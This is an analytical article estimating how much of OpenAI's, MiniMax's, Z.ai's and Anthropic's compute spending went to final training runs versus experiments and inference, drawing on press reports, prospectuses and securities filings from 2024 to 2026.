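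Using all three low estimates gives $130 million, and using all three high ones gives $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, because errors in different inputs partly cancel out. If the errors are independent and log-normally distributed, the 80% range for the cost is about $200–750 million. With R&D compute spending fixed at $5 billion and the other models at $80 million, final training runs would account for 6–17% of that spending.

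For the other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOPs and converted them into dollars. The costs below assume 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, which are round numbers rather than Epoch AI's own inputs:

| Model | FLOPs, 10th to 90th percentile | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10^25 | $14–70 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24–10^25 | $1.4–14 million |
| Sora Turbo | 10^24–10^26 | $1.4–140 million |

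The top of the range for Sora Turbo is a hundred times the bottom, and exceeds the $80 million Epoch AI allowed for all the models except GPT-4.5. The ranges are also wide for reasoning models, at 1–30% of their base models' compute, and for the remaining releases, mostly updates of GPT-4o, at 1–100% of GPT-4o's compute. Still, these models would have to cost several times the estimate to change the conclusion.

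More seriously, the two halves of the calculation may use different prices. The $5 billion is based on what OpenAI paid its suppliers, while the cost of GPT-4.5 is based on general rental prices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. If growth was fairly steady, OpenAI had about 2 billion H100-hours available in 2024. Dividing the $6.8 billion in the first table by that gives roughly $3.40 an hour, which is above Epoch AI's high estimate for GPT-4.5.

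At $3.40 an hour, GPT-4.5's final run would cost about $630 million, and the final-run share would be about 15%. But part of the price gap may not apply to GPT-4.5, because OpenAI also used older chips, which tend to cost more for the same amount of computing, and its bill may include storage and ordinary processors.

### The other $4.5 billion

Denain and Wu list scaling experiments, synthetic data generation and basic research among the uses of the remaining $4.5 billion. In scaling experiments, developers train smaller models to predict how a design will perform at full size. Basic research may not be connected to any planned model.

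The remainder also includes training runs for models that OpenAI hadn't released by the end of March 2025. OpenAI may have abandoned some of these models and still been working on others. It could also have trained a large model only to generate training data for smaller ones, and that run would be hard to assign to a single category.

No published figure divides the $4.5 billion between these uses. The investor documents list training and research separately, but this helps little because final runs account for only 16% of the $3 billion that OpenAI called training. The other $2.5 billion could have paid for a few large unreleased models, or for thousands of small runs that OpenAI also classed as training.

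Epoch AI calculated the remainder by subtraction, so it includes any errors in the other estimates. If GPT-4.5 cost $750 million, the remainder would be $350 million smaller. The remainder also includes spending on rented chips that sat idle between jobs, so not all of it paid for experiments or models.

### Whether most of the compute went to experiments

Epoch AI published the estimate under the headline "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments". In a later list of its main findings for 2025, it attributed the claim to media reporting and wrote that most of the compute "wasn’t used for inference or training runs". But the press reports gave only broad spending totals, and Epoch AI inferred the split between final runs and other R&D. The contrast with training runs is also misleading, because many experiments are smaller training runs.

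The headline is true only if experiments took more than half of the $6.8 billion, or more than $3.4 billion. That would leave at most $1.1 billion for unreleased models, synthetic data and idle time. Three unreleased runs as expensive as GPT-4.5's would make the headline false.

If R&D compute cost $5 billion and inference cost a higher $3.76 billion, total compute spending was about $8.8 billion. Experiments would then need to account for about $4.4 billion, nearly all of the $4.5 billion, to make up half of the total.

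Whether a full-scale run of an unreleased model counts as an experiment depends partly on how "experiment" is defined. A developer may learn a lot from such a run, including whether a bigger model is worth the money. But the run uses as many chips for as long as one that ends in a product, and the developer may have intended to sell the result. Most people would take "experiment" to mean a small test made before committing to something expensive.

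The final-run share depends heavily on OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI believes was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. If OpenAI had been disappointed with the model and not released it, the calculation would have moved $400 million from final runs to the remainder. OpenAI would have used the same amount of compute, but the final-run share would have dropped from 9.6% to 1.6%.

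Counting only released models makes more sense for estimating what a competitor would have to spend once the training methods are known. It is a poor way to estimate the size of a company's biggest training runs, because the biggest may not have led to a release.

The estimate is good evidence for the narrower claim that the final runs of released models used less than half of OpenAI's R&D compute. This holds under every alternative considered here, including the higher rental price and the higher inference bill. The share is measured by spending, and the share of FLOPs could be different. If final runs had 35% utilisation and everything else averaged 15%, final runs would account for about 20% of the FLOPs.

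### GPT-5 and the problem of forecasting

Each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before it. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern and probably used less than even GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

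Epoch AI's explanation is a change in post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more effective. Epoch AI estimated that they could reduce the pretraining needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to cut its pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance.

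The illustration assigns the $200 million to GPT-4.5, half of the $400 million in Epoch AI's breakdown for 2024. Its footnote suggests a cost slightly below $500 million. The example is useful for showing the size of the saving but not as a cost estimate.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have required more experiments, high-quality training tasks and time than the company had. Rivals were ahead of it in coding, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

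GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, although its final training run was smaller. Someone who tracked only final runs might therefore have concluded that OpenAI was cutting back on compute. A larger R&D budget also doesn't necessarily produce a proportionally larger final run, since GPT-5's was smaller despite an 80% rise in projected spending.

Nobody can say exactly what GPT-5 cost to develop because, as Sevilla and colleagues explain, there is no clear way to decide how much of the work on o1 and o3 to count, or whether to include failed experiments. For a rough comparison, they estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months between o3's full release in April 2025 and GPT-5's release. If GPT-5's final run cost less than the $400 million estimated for GPT-4.5, it was under a tenth of that $5 billion. However, some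 of the $5 billion must have gone to other projects, and some of the work on GPT-5 must have happened earlier.

Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary, because further increases in post-training would soon raise the total substantially. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, but Epoch AI thought this rate could hardly last much more than a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 came out in 2026, but readers can't confirm the prediction from OpenAI's published spending totals, which don't give the cost of individual runs.

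### Spending in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's R&D expense rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to the audited accounts that Zitron saw. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) reports that people familiar with the figures confirmed them to the Financial Times. The accounts are better evidence than the 2024 investor documents because they record a completed year. But they cover all R&D, not just compute, so dividing the cost of final training runs by $19.18 billion would understate those runs' share of R&D compute.

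OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are a closer measure of its spending on compute. It paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D in 2025, which Zitron thinks was most likely the cost of training models. "Training" here would have to include experiments as well as final runs, since the accounts don't separate the two.

Epoch AI's estimates are somewhat lower. It describes OpenAI's planned compute spending of $50 billion in 2026 as roughly triple the 2025 amount, which puts 2025 at about $17 billion. It also estimates that R&D and inference took about equal shares of compute in 2025. R&D compute would then be a little over $8 billion, close to the $9 billion that Epoch AI had projected. A reasonable range for 2025 is therefore $8 billion to $11 billion, around twice the 2024 estimate.

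The $50 billion for 2026 comes from court testimony in May by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) says it covers both developing models and serving them to customers. The forecast may have been too low, because The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* reported at the start of December that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. Cash burn is the money a whole company pays out beyond what it takes in, so the $45 billion is not a second estimate of compute spending.

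Projections to 2030 are harder still to compare:

| Projection | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investor target, February 2026 | About $600 billion | Compute |
| Internal documents, early 2026 | $665 billion | Training and running models |
| Presentation, July 2026 | About $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure |

Stan (2026) warns in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that part of the increase between February and July may reflect the broader category. According to The Decoder, the $665 billion includes nearly $440 billion for training. If OpenAI still used "training" as it did in 2024, much of that would be for work other than final runs.

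The later figures don't isolate final runs, so none of them updates the final-run share. Epoch AI still relied on the 2024 estimate of that share when it discussed OpenAI's compute in September 2026. Denain and Wu found that final runs were also a minority of R&D compute spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which makes the result for OpenAI more believable but doesn't show how OpenAI's share has changed since 2024. In June 2026, OpenAI applied to sell shares to the public, but it filed the papers confidentially.

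Applying the 10% share from 2024 to 2026 would be a guess. If spending on final runs had stayed at $480 million in 2025, the share would have fallen to about 5% of the $9 billion spent on R&D compute. RL could raise the share again because it takes so much chip time per FLOP. If half of the $50 billion for 2026 goes to R&D, a 10% share would mean $2.5 billion for final runs, about the cost of six GPT-4.5 runs.

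## MiniMax and Z.ai: estimating final training runs from stock-market prospectuses

The estimate for OpenAI relied on documents that journalists had seen, which covered a year that wasn't over yet. Better spending figures appeared when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Companies that do this have to publish a prospectus describing their business and finances for investors, and both prospectuses gave the company's spending on compute for R&D.

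Neither company gave the cost of its final training runs. In March 2026, Denain and Wu estimated those costs from the models' FLOPs and compared them with the disclosed spending:

| Company | R&D compute | Final-run share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending was meant to cover October 2024 to September 2025 for MiniMax and July 2024 to June 2025 for Z.ai, but the dollar amounts in the table seem to be for other periods.

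### What the companies disclosed

MiniMax develops language, video and speech models. Its draft prospectus lists the computing cost of serving customers under cost of sales and "cloud services expenses related to training" under R&D. The R&D item covers model training, experiments with model designs, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes. It is very close to MiniMax's spending on R&D compute, and it includes inference used for testing. MiniMax rents all its R&D compute, so the figure doesn't omit any company-owned chips.

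| Period | MiniMax's cloud spending on training |
| --- | --- |
| January to December 2024 | $140.6 million |
| January to September 2024 | $103.1 million |
| January to September 2025 | $142.4 million |
| October 2024 to September 2025, by calculation | $179.9 million |

The last row adds the final quarter of 2024 ($37.5 million) to the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu describe this period, but their $141 million matches calendar 2024.

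The published percentages suggest that the calculation used the right total, $179.9 million, and that only the dollar amount in the article, $141 million, is wrong. Removing the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share by 10.4 percentage points. Denain and Wu put the cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, at $18 million, which is 10% of $179.9 million but 13% of $141 million. If the calculation did use $141 million, correcting the total while keeping the same final runs would lower the share from 22.6% to about 18%.

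Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, reports in yuan. GF Securities' *智谱（02513.HK）* (2026), a broker's research note, puts Z.ai's R&D computing fees at 1.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, out of a total R&D expense of 1.6 billion. At Denain and Wu's exchange rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the fees come to $160 million. If the fees for the twelve months to June 2025 totalled $216 million, they were $56 million in the second half of 2024. Computing would then have risen from 30% of Z.ai's R&D expense in that half-year to 72% in the next.

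The $216 million also fits calendar 2024 better. Z.ai's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its registered name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology, gives an R&D expense of 2.2 billion yuan for 2024. The $216 million is 71% of that, almost the same proportion as in early 2025. If the proportion was steady, Z.ai spent about $290 million on R&D compute from July 2024 to June 2025. If Denain and Wu used $216 million in their calculation, final runs would be about 9% of the $290 million. If they used the right total, as they seem to have done for MiniMax, the share is still 12.3%.

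### The hardware that Z.ai owns

Z.ai's R&D compute figure covers only fees paid to outside suppliers. According to Denain and Wu, Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, but its prospectus doesn't show how much of that equipment's cost belongs to R&D. The company records the cost of its own servers as depreciation (their yearly loss of value) rather than as fees for computing services.

This omission makes the final-run share too high. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final runs from FLOPs, so their estimate includes all the chips Z.ai used for those runs, whoever owned them. Z.ai's R&D total includes only the chips it rented.

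Z.ai's accounts give an upper bound on the error. Depreciation on all its property and equipment was 270 million yuan in 2024, or about $38 million. Even if all of that equipment was used for R&D computing, adding the $38 million to the $216 million would lower the final-run share only from 12.3% to 10.5%. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending puts Z.ai's R&D compute in the first half of 2025 at $183 million instead of $160 million, perhaps because it includes some of this hardware. Owned equipment probably matters less for later periods, since Z.ai's capital expenditure fell from 462 million yuan in 2024 to 75 million in 2025.

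### From FLOPs to dollars

To allow for the delay between training and release, Denain and Wu looked at models MiniMax released in 2025 and models Z.ai released between October 2024 and September 2025. They took most of the FLOP counts from Epoch AI's database. Where a developer had published too little for a precise count, they used a wide range. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

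They then converted the FLOPs into chip-hours and then into dollars, assuming both companies used H800s at $1.50–3.00 an hour. They assumed utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and fine-tuning, lower than Epoch AI usually assumes, because an H800 moves data more slowly than an H100. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, 23% and $2.12, a model that took 10^24 FLOPs would need 1.2 million chip-hours and cost $2.6 million.

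Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. They drew the inputs from log-normal distributions, in which a value twice the midpoint is as likely as one half the midpoint, and again treated the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final-run share is, provided that the ranges are realistic.

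Each draw used the same utilisation and price for all the models. Drawing separate values for each model would narrow the final range, because a high cost for one would often offset a low cost for another. A common price is reasonable because a company probably pays similar rates for all its chips. A common utilisation is harder to defend for MiniMax, whose video and language models may run at quite different efficiencies.

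The assumed peak speed may also be wrong. Z.ai told investors that it hadn't relied on any items subject to US export controls between 2022 and mid-2025. If that includes rented chips, Z.ai can't have trained its models on H800s. The effect on cost is unclear, because a slower chip would need more hours but would probably rent for less.

Denain and Wu used a peak of 1,513 trillion FLOP/s for MiniMax-M2, the only model in the sample that its developer trained in 8-bit format. The H800's 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit peak. At the same utilisation, using the lower figure raises M2's estimated cost by 31%.

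### How much utilisation and price matter

The companies' R&D bills are fixed, so a higher price per chip-hour means they bought fewer hours, and the final runs account for a larger share of them. Lower utilisation also raises that share, because each final run needs more chip-hours.

The table scales the published shares to other values, assuming that the shares correspond to the midpoints in the first row and that the cost of RL changes in the same proportion as the other costs.

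| Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | MiniMax | Z.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23% | $2.12 | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| 35% | $1.50 | 10% | 6% |
| 35% | $3.00 | 21% | 11% |
| 15% | $1.50 | 24% | 13% |
| 15% | $3.00 | 49% | 27% |

Final runs use less than half of R&D compute in every row, though MiniMax's share is only just below half in the last row. Both inputs are unlikely to be that unfavourable at once. With the FLOPs fixed, the distributions for utilisation and price give a 90% range from about half to twice the middle estimate.

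DeepSeek's experience suggests that the true shares may be lower than the published ones. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining reached 35% utilisation on H800s, calculated with the parameter formula, at the top of Denain and Wu's range. If MiniMax and Z.ai matched that utilisation and paid the midpoint price, their shares would be about 15% and 8%. But DeepSeek's engineers put unusual effort into efficiency, and V3 did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits.

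The choice of which models to count can matter more than either input. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs includes Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, at a low-precision estimate of 3.6 × 10^25. Training it would have cost about $94 million at the midpoints, over three times the combined cost of the Z.ai models that Denain and Wu counted. GLM-4-Plus came out in August 2024, too early for their sample. If Z.ai had released it in October, the same method would have put final runs at more than half of the $216 million.

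The estimate for GLM-4-Plus is probably too high, though. Z.ai's entire R&D expense in the first half of 2024, including staff pay, was 859 million yuan ($119 million). A $94 million final run would have taken nearly four-fifths of that.

### MiniMax without its video models

Hailuo 02 is the most uncertain item in MiniMax's total. Denain and Wu estimated its training cost at a median of $18 million, with a 90% range of $5–51 million. The median is about 40% of the company's spending on final runs. At the top of the range, Hailuo 02 would add $33 million to the middle estimate, which is 18% of MiniMax's R&D compute.

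They defend the median by pointing out that Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and that companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models. But revenue is a weak guide to training costs. MiniMax's Talkie app, known as Xingye in China, earned slightly more than Hailuo in the first nine months of 2025, and 60% of that came from advertising. Advertising revenue depends on how many people use an app, and is a poor measure of how much computation went into the model behind it.

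Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final-run share is 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4–23.5%. The middle estimate is close to Z.ai's share and not far above OpenAI's. But the calculation removes only Hailuo's final training runs. The R&D total still includes Hailuo's experiments, test runs and data preparation, so 12.2% is too low an estimate for the rest of the company.

To correct this, we would need to know how much of MiniMax's R&D compute spending went to video, but the prospectus doesn't break down training spending by type of model. If video took a third, in line with Hailuo's share of revenue, final runs would account for 12.2 ÷ 0.67, or about 18%, of the R&D compute spending on the other models. If video took 46%, which the two percentages imply was Hailuo's share of final-run spending, the figure would return to 22.6%.

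### Reinforcement learning and the cost of MiniMax-M1

Denain and Wu used a separate, lower utilisation for RL because generating rollouts uses chips inefficiently. The article gives the range as 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. They more likely used the appendix's range, since the appendix describes the simulation in more detail, but the article doesn't confirm this.

The geometric midpoints are 10% and 3.2%, so the same RL run costs about three times as much under the appendix's range. The effect on the final-run share depends on how much RL the companies did. If RL made up a fifth of Z.ai's final-run spending under the higher range, switching to the lower one would raise total final-run spending by 43% and the share from 12.3% to 17.6%.

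In its 2025 technical report on the reasoning model MiniMax-M1, MiniMax disclosed that the model's RL run took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost about $535,000 in rent. That is 258,048 chip-hours at about $2.07 each, which is close to the middle of Denain and Wu's range. At exactly $2 an hour, the same amount would pay for 21.8 days, so the figures are consistent, allowing for rounding.

Calculating the FLOPs also requires the utilisation. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 9.2 × 10^23 FLOPs in those three weeks. The run therefore took between 4.6 × 10^22 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOPs if utilisation was 5–20%, and between 9 × 10^21 and 9 × 10^22 if it was 1–10%.

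An outsider can also work in the other direction, from FLOPs to cost. Suppose the run took 5 × 10^22 FLOPs, an invented figure within both ranges. At $2.07 an hour, the outsider would estimate the rent at $290,000 assuming 10% utilisation, or about $910,000 assuming 3.2%. The true figure is between the two estimates and not very close to either.

M1's RL cost about 0.3% of MiniMax's $179.9 million training bill, and a little over 1% of the company's estimated spending on final runs. If the costs of its other RL runs were similarly small, the choice of utilisation range would hardly affect MiniMax's final-run share. But later models may have used much more RL, and M1's cost is no guide to what Z.ai spent.

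Like DeepSeek's $294,000 for R1, the $535,000 leaves out the pretraining of the model that M1 started from.

### A share of spending and a share of FLOPs

The final-run percentages are shares of spending. Denain and Wu warn that final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOPs, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

If the chips all cost the same per hour, the share of FLOPs is

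FLOP share = S × F ÷ (S × F + (1 − S) × E)

where S is the final-run share of spending, F is the utilisation of final runs and E is the average utilisation of all other R&D compute.

Of every $100 MiniMax spent on R&D compute, $22.60 went to final runs and $77.40 to other work. If final runs had 23% utilisation and other work averaged 10%, multiplying each amount by its utilisation gives relative FLOPs of 5.2 and 7.7, so final runs would account for 40% of the total. Under the same assumptions, Z.ai's final runs would account for 12.3% of spending but 24% of FLOPs.

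| Average utilisation of other R&D | MiniMax's FLOP share | Z.ai's FLOP share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23% | 23% | 12% |
| 10% | 40% | 24% |
| 5% | 57% | 39% |

Final runs would account for more than half of MiniMax's FLOPs if the rest of its R&D compute averaged less than 6.7% utilisation. That is possible if the rest included a lot of text generation, idle time or both. For Z.ai, the threshold is 3.2%. At least for MiniMax, it is therefore much more certain that final runs are a minority of spending than that they are a minority of FLOPs.

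A competitor planning a budget needs the share of spending, because it will also have to pay for chips that sit idle. Someone comparing the computation used to find a recipe with the computation used to carry it out needs the share of FLOPs.

### Whether followers need fewer experiments

OpenAI's models were among the most capable in 2024, while those of MiniMax and Z.ai were behind. Denain and Wu use the three companies to examine the hypothesis that followers can spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than leading developers can. A leading developer has many plausible ideas and has to run experiments to find out which ones work on a large scale. Followers should be able to skip some of these experiments because they can read the leader's papers, hire its staff or train on its models' outputs. Even knowing that something is possible helps them decide what to try.

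MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, since it is more than twice OpenAI's share. There is also some evidence that MiniMax learned from a leading developer's models. Anthropic accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to use as training data, a practice often called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that these exchanges may have supplied 100 billion tokens. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model.

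Z.ai's 12.3% share doesn't clearly fit, because it is close to OpenAI's even though Z.ai was also behind the frontier and had a far smaller budget. Denain and Wu mention a test in which a later Z.ai model, GLM-5, often identified itself as Claude. They give this little weight because a model could learn to do this from AI-written text on the web.

The estimates are too uncertain to rank the companies. Uncertainty in utilisation and price alone gives Z.ai a 90% range of about 6–25%, and the 80% range calculated earlier for OpenAI was 6–17%. MiniMax's lead over Z.ai is somewhat more reliable than its lead over OpenAI, because the two Chinese companies may have paid similar prices and reached similar utilisation, in which case errors in those inputs would move both shares in the same direction. But most of MiniMax's lead comes from Hailuo 02, the model with the least certain cost.

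Even exact shares wouldn't show whether a developer had saved money by copying, because copying can make final runs cheaper as well as experiments. Suppose a leader spends $90 million on experiments and $10 million on a final run. A follower learns enough from the leader to halve its spending on experiments, and uses good training data from the leader's model to halve the cost of its final run. It spends $45 million and $5 million, so its final-run share is still 10%, although copying has saved it $50 million.

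A company's share also depends on which models it releases. If OpenAI had not released GPT-4.5, its share would have been 1.6%, and MiniMax's would have been fourteen times OpenAI's. That would have looked like strong support for the catch-up hypothesis, even though OpenAI would have run exactly the same experiments.

In absolute terms, MiniMax spent about $139 million and Z.ai about $189 million on everything other than final runs, compared with OpenAI's $4.5 billion. We would expect this gap if followers can skip experiments, but also if they couldn't afford more, and their weaker models may partly result from that.

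*Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that learning from others hasn't eliminated the cost of experiments, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on them than on final runs. A large cost does remain, although some of the money may have gone to synthetic data or unreleased models instead. One reason for the remaining cost is that public information about a breakthrough is usually incomplete. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team took about seven months to come close to reproducing.

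Comparing the same company at different times would be a better test, because products and accounting would vary less than they do between companies. If the hypothesis is right, a developer's final-run share should fall as it approaches the frontier and has fewer ideas left to copy. Z.ai's later accounts don't yet allow this comparison, because their R&D totals include pay as well as computing. R&D expense rose 45% in 2025, to 3.18 billion yuan, and Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports 2.13 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) attributes the 2025 growth to both pay and computing.

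## Anthropic in 2026: compute in its securities filing and its published compute shares

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. US regulators require this document, which includes the company's accounts, before a company sells shares to the public. An amendment on 2 November added results for July to September. Both documents are preliminary, so the figures could still change. In September, Anthropic had published two percentages describing how it divides its research computing. The accounts help to settle what an earlier press figure meant, but they are hard to combine with the percentages.

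### Two readings of $4.1 billion

Near the end of 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion that year on training its models. "Training" might have meant only the final runs of released models, or all computing that didn't serve customers. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took about a tenth of R&D compute, so misreading the term could lead to an error of a factor of ten.

Epoch AI chose the broad meaning and entered the $4.1 billion as R&D compute in its breakdown of company spending. It took the other entries from the same reporting, which said Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, so those costs were 60% of $4.5 billion, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI treated the full $2.7 billion as inference. Total expenses were $9.7 billion, which left $2.9 billion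 for staff and everything else. Epoch AI called its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

Anthropic's total compute spending supports this reading. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), The Information put Anthropic's cloud spending for 2025 at $6.8 billion, which is exactly the sum of the $4.1 billion and the $2.7 billion. If the $4.1 billion had covered only final runs, spending on experiments would have pushed the total well above that. The match is weaker evidence if The Information calculated its total by adding the same two amounts.

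The filing provides a looser check that doesn't depend on press reports for the total. Sacra, a research firm, gives Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense as $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025 and $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026. If the bill rose every quarter, the last quarter of 2025 cost at least $1.5 billion, the average of the three quarters before it, and at most $4.5 billion, the average of the two after it. That would put the 2025 total between $5.8 billion and $8.9 billion. Subtracting $2.7 billion for inference would leave $3.1–6.2 billion for all other compute.

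The $4.1 billion figure fits comfortably in that range as the total for R&D compute. If it covered only final runs, they would account for at least two-thirds of R&D compute, far above the 10–23% estimated for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, so Epoch AI's reading is very probably right.

The inference figure is the weakest part of this argument. Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon, Google and other cloud companies when customers use Claude through them, and these payments came to $360 million in 2025. If Anthropic counts them among the costs of serving customers, inference compute was closer to $2.3 billion. More of the compute spending could then have gone to experiments outside the $4.1 billion, but not nearly enough to make the narrow reading plausible.

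### Where compute appears in the accounts

A US company normally sorts its expenses by purpose, and Anthropic's compute falls under more than one of these headings. The usual arrangement is as follows:

| Line in the accounts | Compute it normally includes | Other costs it normally includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of revenue | Inference for paying customers | Customer support, payment fees |
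| Research and development | Experiments, final runs, rollouts, synthetic data, testing | Researchers' pay, including shares |
| Sales and marketing | Sometimes inference for free users | Advertising, sales staff |
| General and administrative | Staff use of AI for office work | Management, legal work |

"Compute and infrastructure" is a total that combines spending from several expense lines. Sacra notes that it includes more than the cost of serving customers' requests. The word "infrastructure" also suggests the total covers more than AI chips, perhaps storage and networking.

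Inference is a cost of revenue when Claude answers a customer and an R&D expense when Claude writes code for Anthropic's own experiments.

For accounting purposes, abandoned experiments and the final runs of successful models both count as research and development, as do pretraining and RL. Even a complete breakdown of compute by accounting line would therefore give only the denominator of the final-run share, which is total R&D compute. The compute used for final runs would have to come from another source, as it did for MiniMax and Z.ai.

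### The first half of 2026

Anthropic reported compute costs of $8.9 billion and an R&D expense of $9.74 billion for January to June. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on a leaked draft of the filing, gives revenue of $16.3 billion. Compute therefore cost about 55% of revenue.

Journalists estimate the cost of serving customers at less than a third of the compute bill, or under $3 billion. That would leave at least $6 billion, most of it for R&D.

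| January to June 2026 | Amount | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | Anthropic |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | Anthropic |
| R&D expense | $9.74 billion | Anthropic |
| Compute for serving customers | Under $3 billion | Journalists' estimate |
| All other compute | Over $6 billion | Subtraction |

The R&D expense of $9.74 billion is the number most likely to mislead, because it looks like the amount Anthropic spends on creating models. It is larger than the company's whole compute bill, so at least $0.8 billion of it paid for something other than compute, even if none of the compute served customers. If a third of the compute served customers and the rest was for research, R&D compute cost $6.0 billion and the other $3.8 billion went mainly to people. Treating the whole R&D expense as compute would then overstate R&D compute by more than 60%.

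The journalists' estimate also deserves some scepticism. It puts inference at less than $3 billion out of $16.3 billion in revenue, or under 18%, whereas Epoch AI estimated 60% for 2025. The share could have fallen that far if Anthropic found cheaper ways to run its models or sold more of its expensive ones. But that would imply a gross margin of at least 82% before any other cost of serving customers, and Epoch AI considered only margins of 40–80% when it estimated how much of Claude's revenue came through cloud partners. The journalists' estimate might leave out free users, or the cost of capacity that Anthropic keeps ready for busy periods. If serving customers took half of the compute bill, R&D compute would be $4.5 billion instead of about $6 billion.

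By Epoch AI's reading, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in all of 2025. By either figure, it spent more than that in the first six months of 2026.

### The third quarter and the growth in spending

Anthropic's compute costs for July to September were $9.863 billion, more than for the whole first half of the year. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, puts them at 58% of revenue for the quarter. The share was about 48% in the second quarter.

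Anthropic attributed its lower profit margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its usual capacity. That was half the quarter's compute spending. If the short-term capacity cost 1.5 times the usual price (a figure invented for illustration), the $5 billion bought what $3.3 billion normally would, and the quarter's total spending bought 17% less compute than it would have at the usual price.

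This capacity was only part of the reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss in the third, though Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames it for the change. Operating profit is revenue minus running costs, before financing and tax. If the ratio of compute to revenue had stayed at its second-quarter level, compute would have cost $1.7 billion less and Anthropic would have made a profit. It would also have made a profit, even with the expensive compute, without the roughly $2 billion of charges it recorded for matching donations.

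In the accounts, compute made up 56% of the quarter's running costs of about $17.6 billion. Share-based pay and non-cash donations, including the $2 billion, came to roughly $3.1 billion. That leaves about $4.6 billion for salaries, payments to cloud partners, marketing and other costs.

Anthropic's net loss is no guide to its compute. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports a loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter and attributes it largely to computing costs. Those costs can't have been largely responsible, because they came to less than half the loss and revenue more than covered them. The operating loss was $567 million, so nearly all of the net loss came from items counted after the operating result.

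The likely cause is the one that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives for the company's reported loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic had issued notes, a form of debt that investors could exchange for shares. As the shares rose in value, the company had to record a larger obligation to the noteholders, although it paid them no cash. Its cash flow in the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

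*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) multiplies the third quarter's spending by four to get an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Spending therefore rose about 91-fold between the middle of 2023 and the middle of the third quarter of 2026, or about 4.2-fold a year, which agrees with the 4x in the title. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

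The increases were uneven:

| Period | Compute spending | Multiple of the earlier period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | 5.8 |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | 2.7 |
| January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | 4.3, compared with the same months of 2025 |

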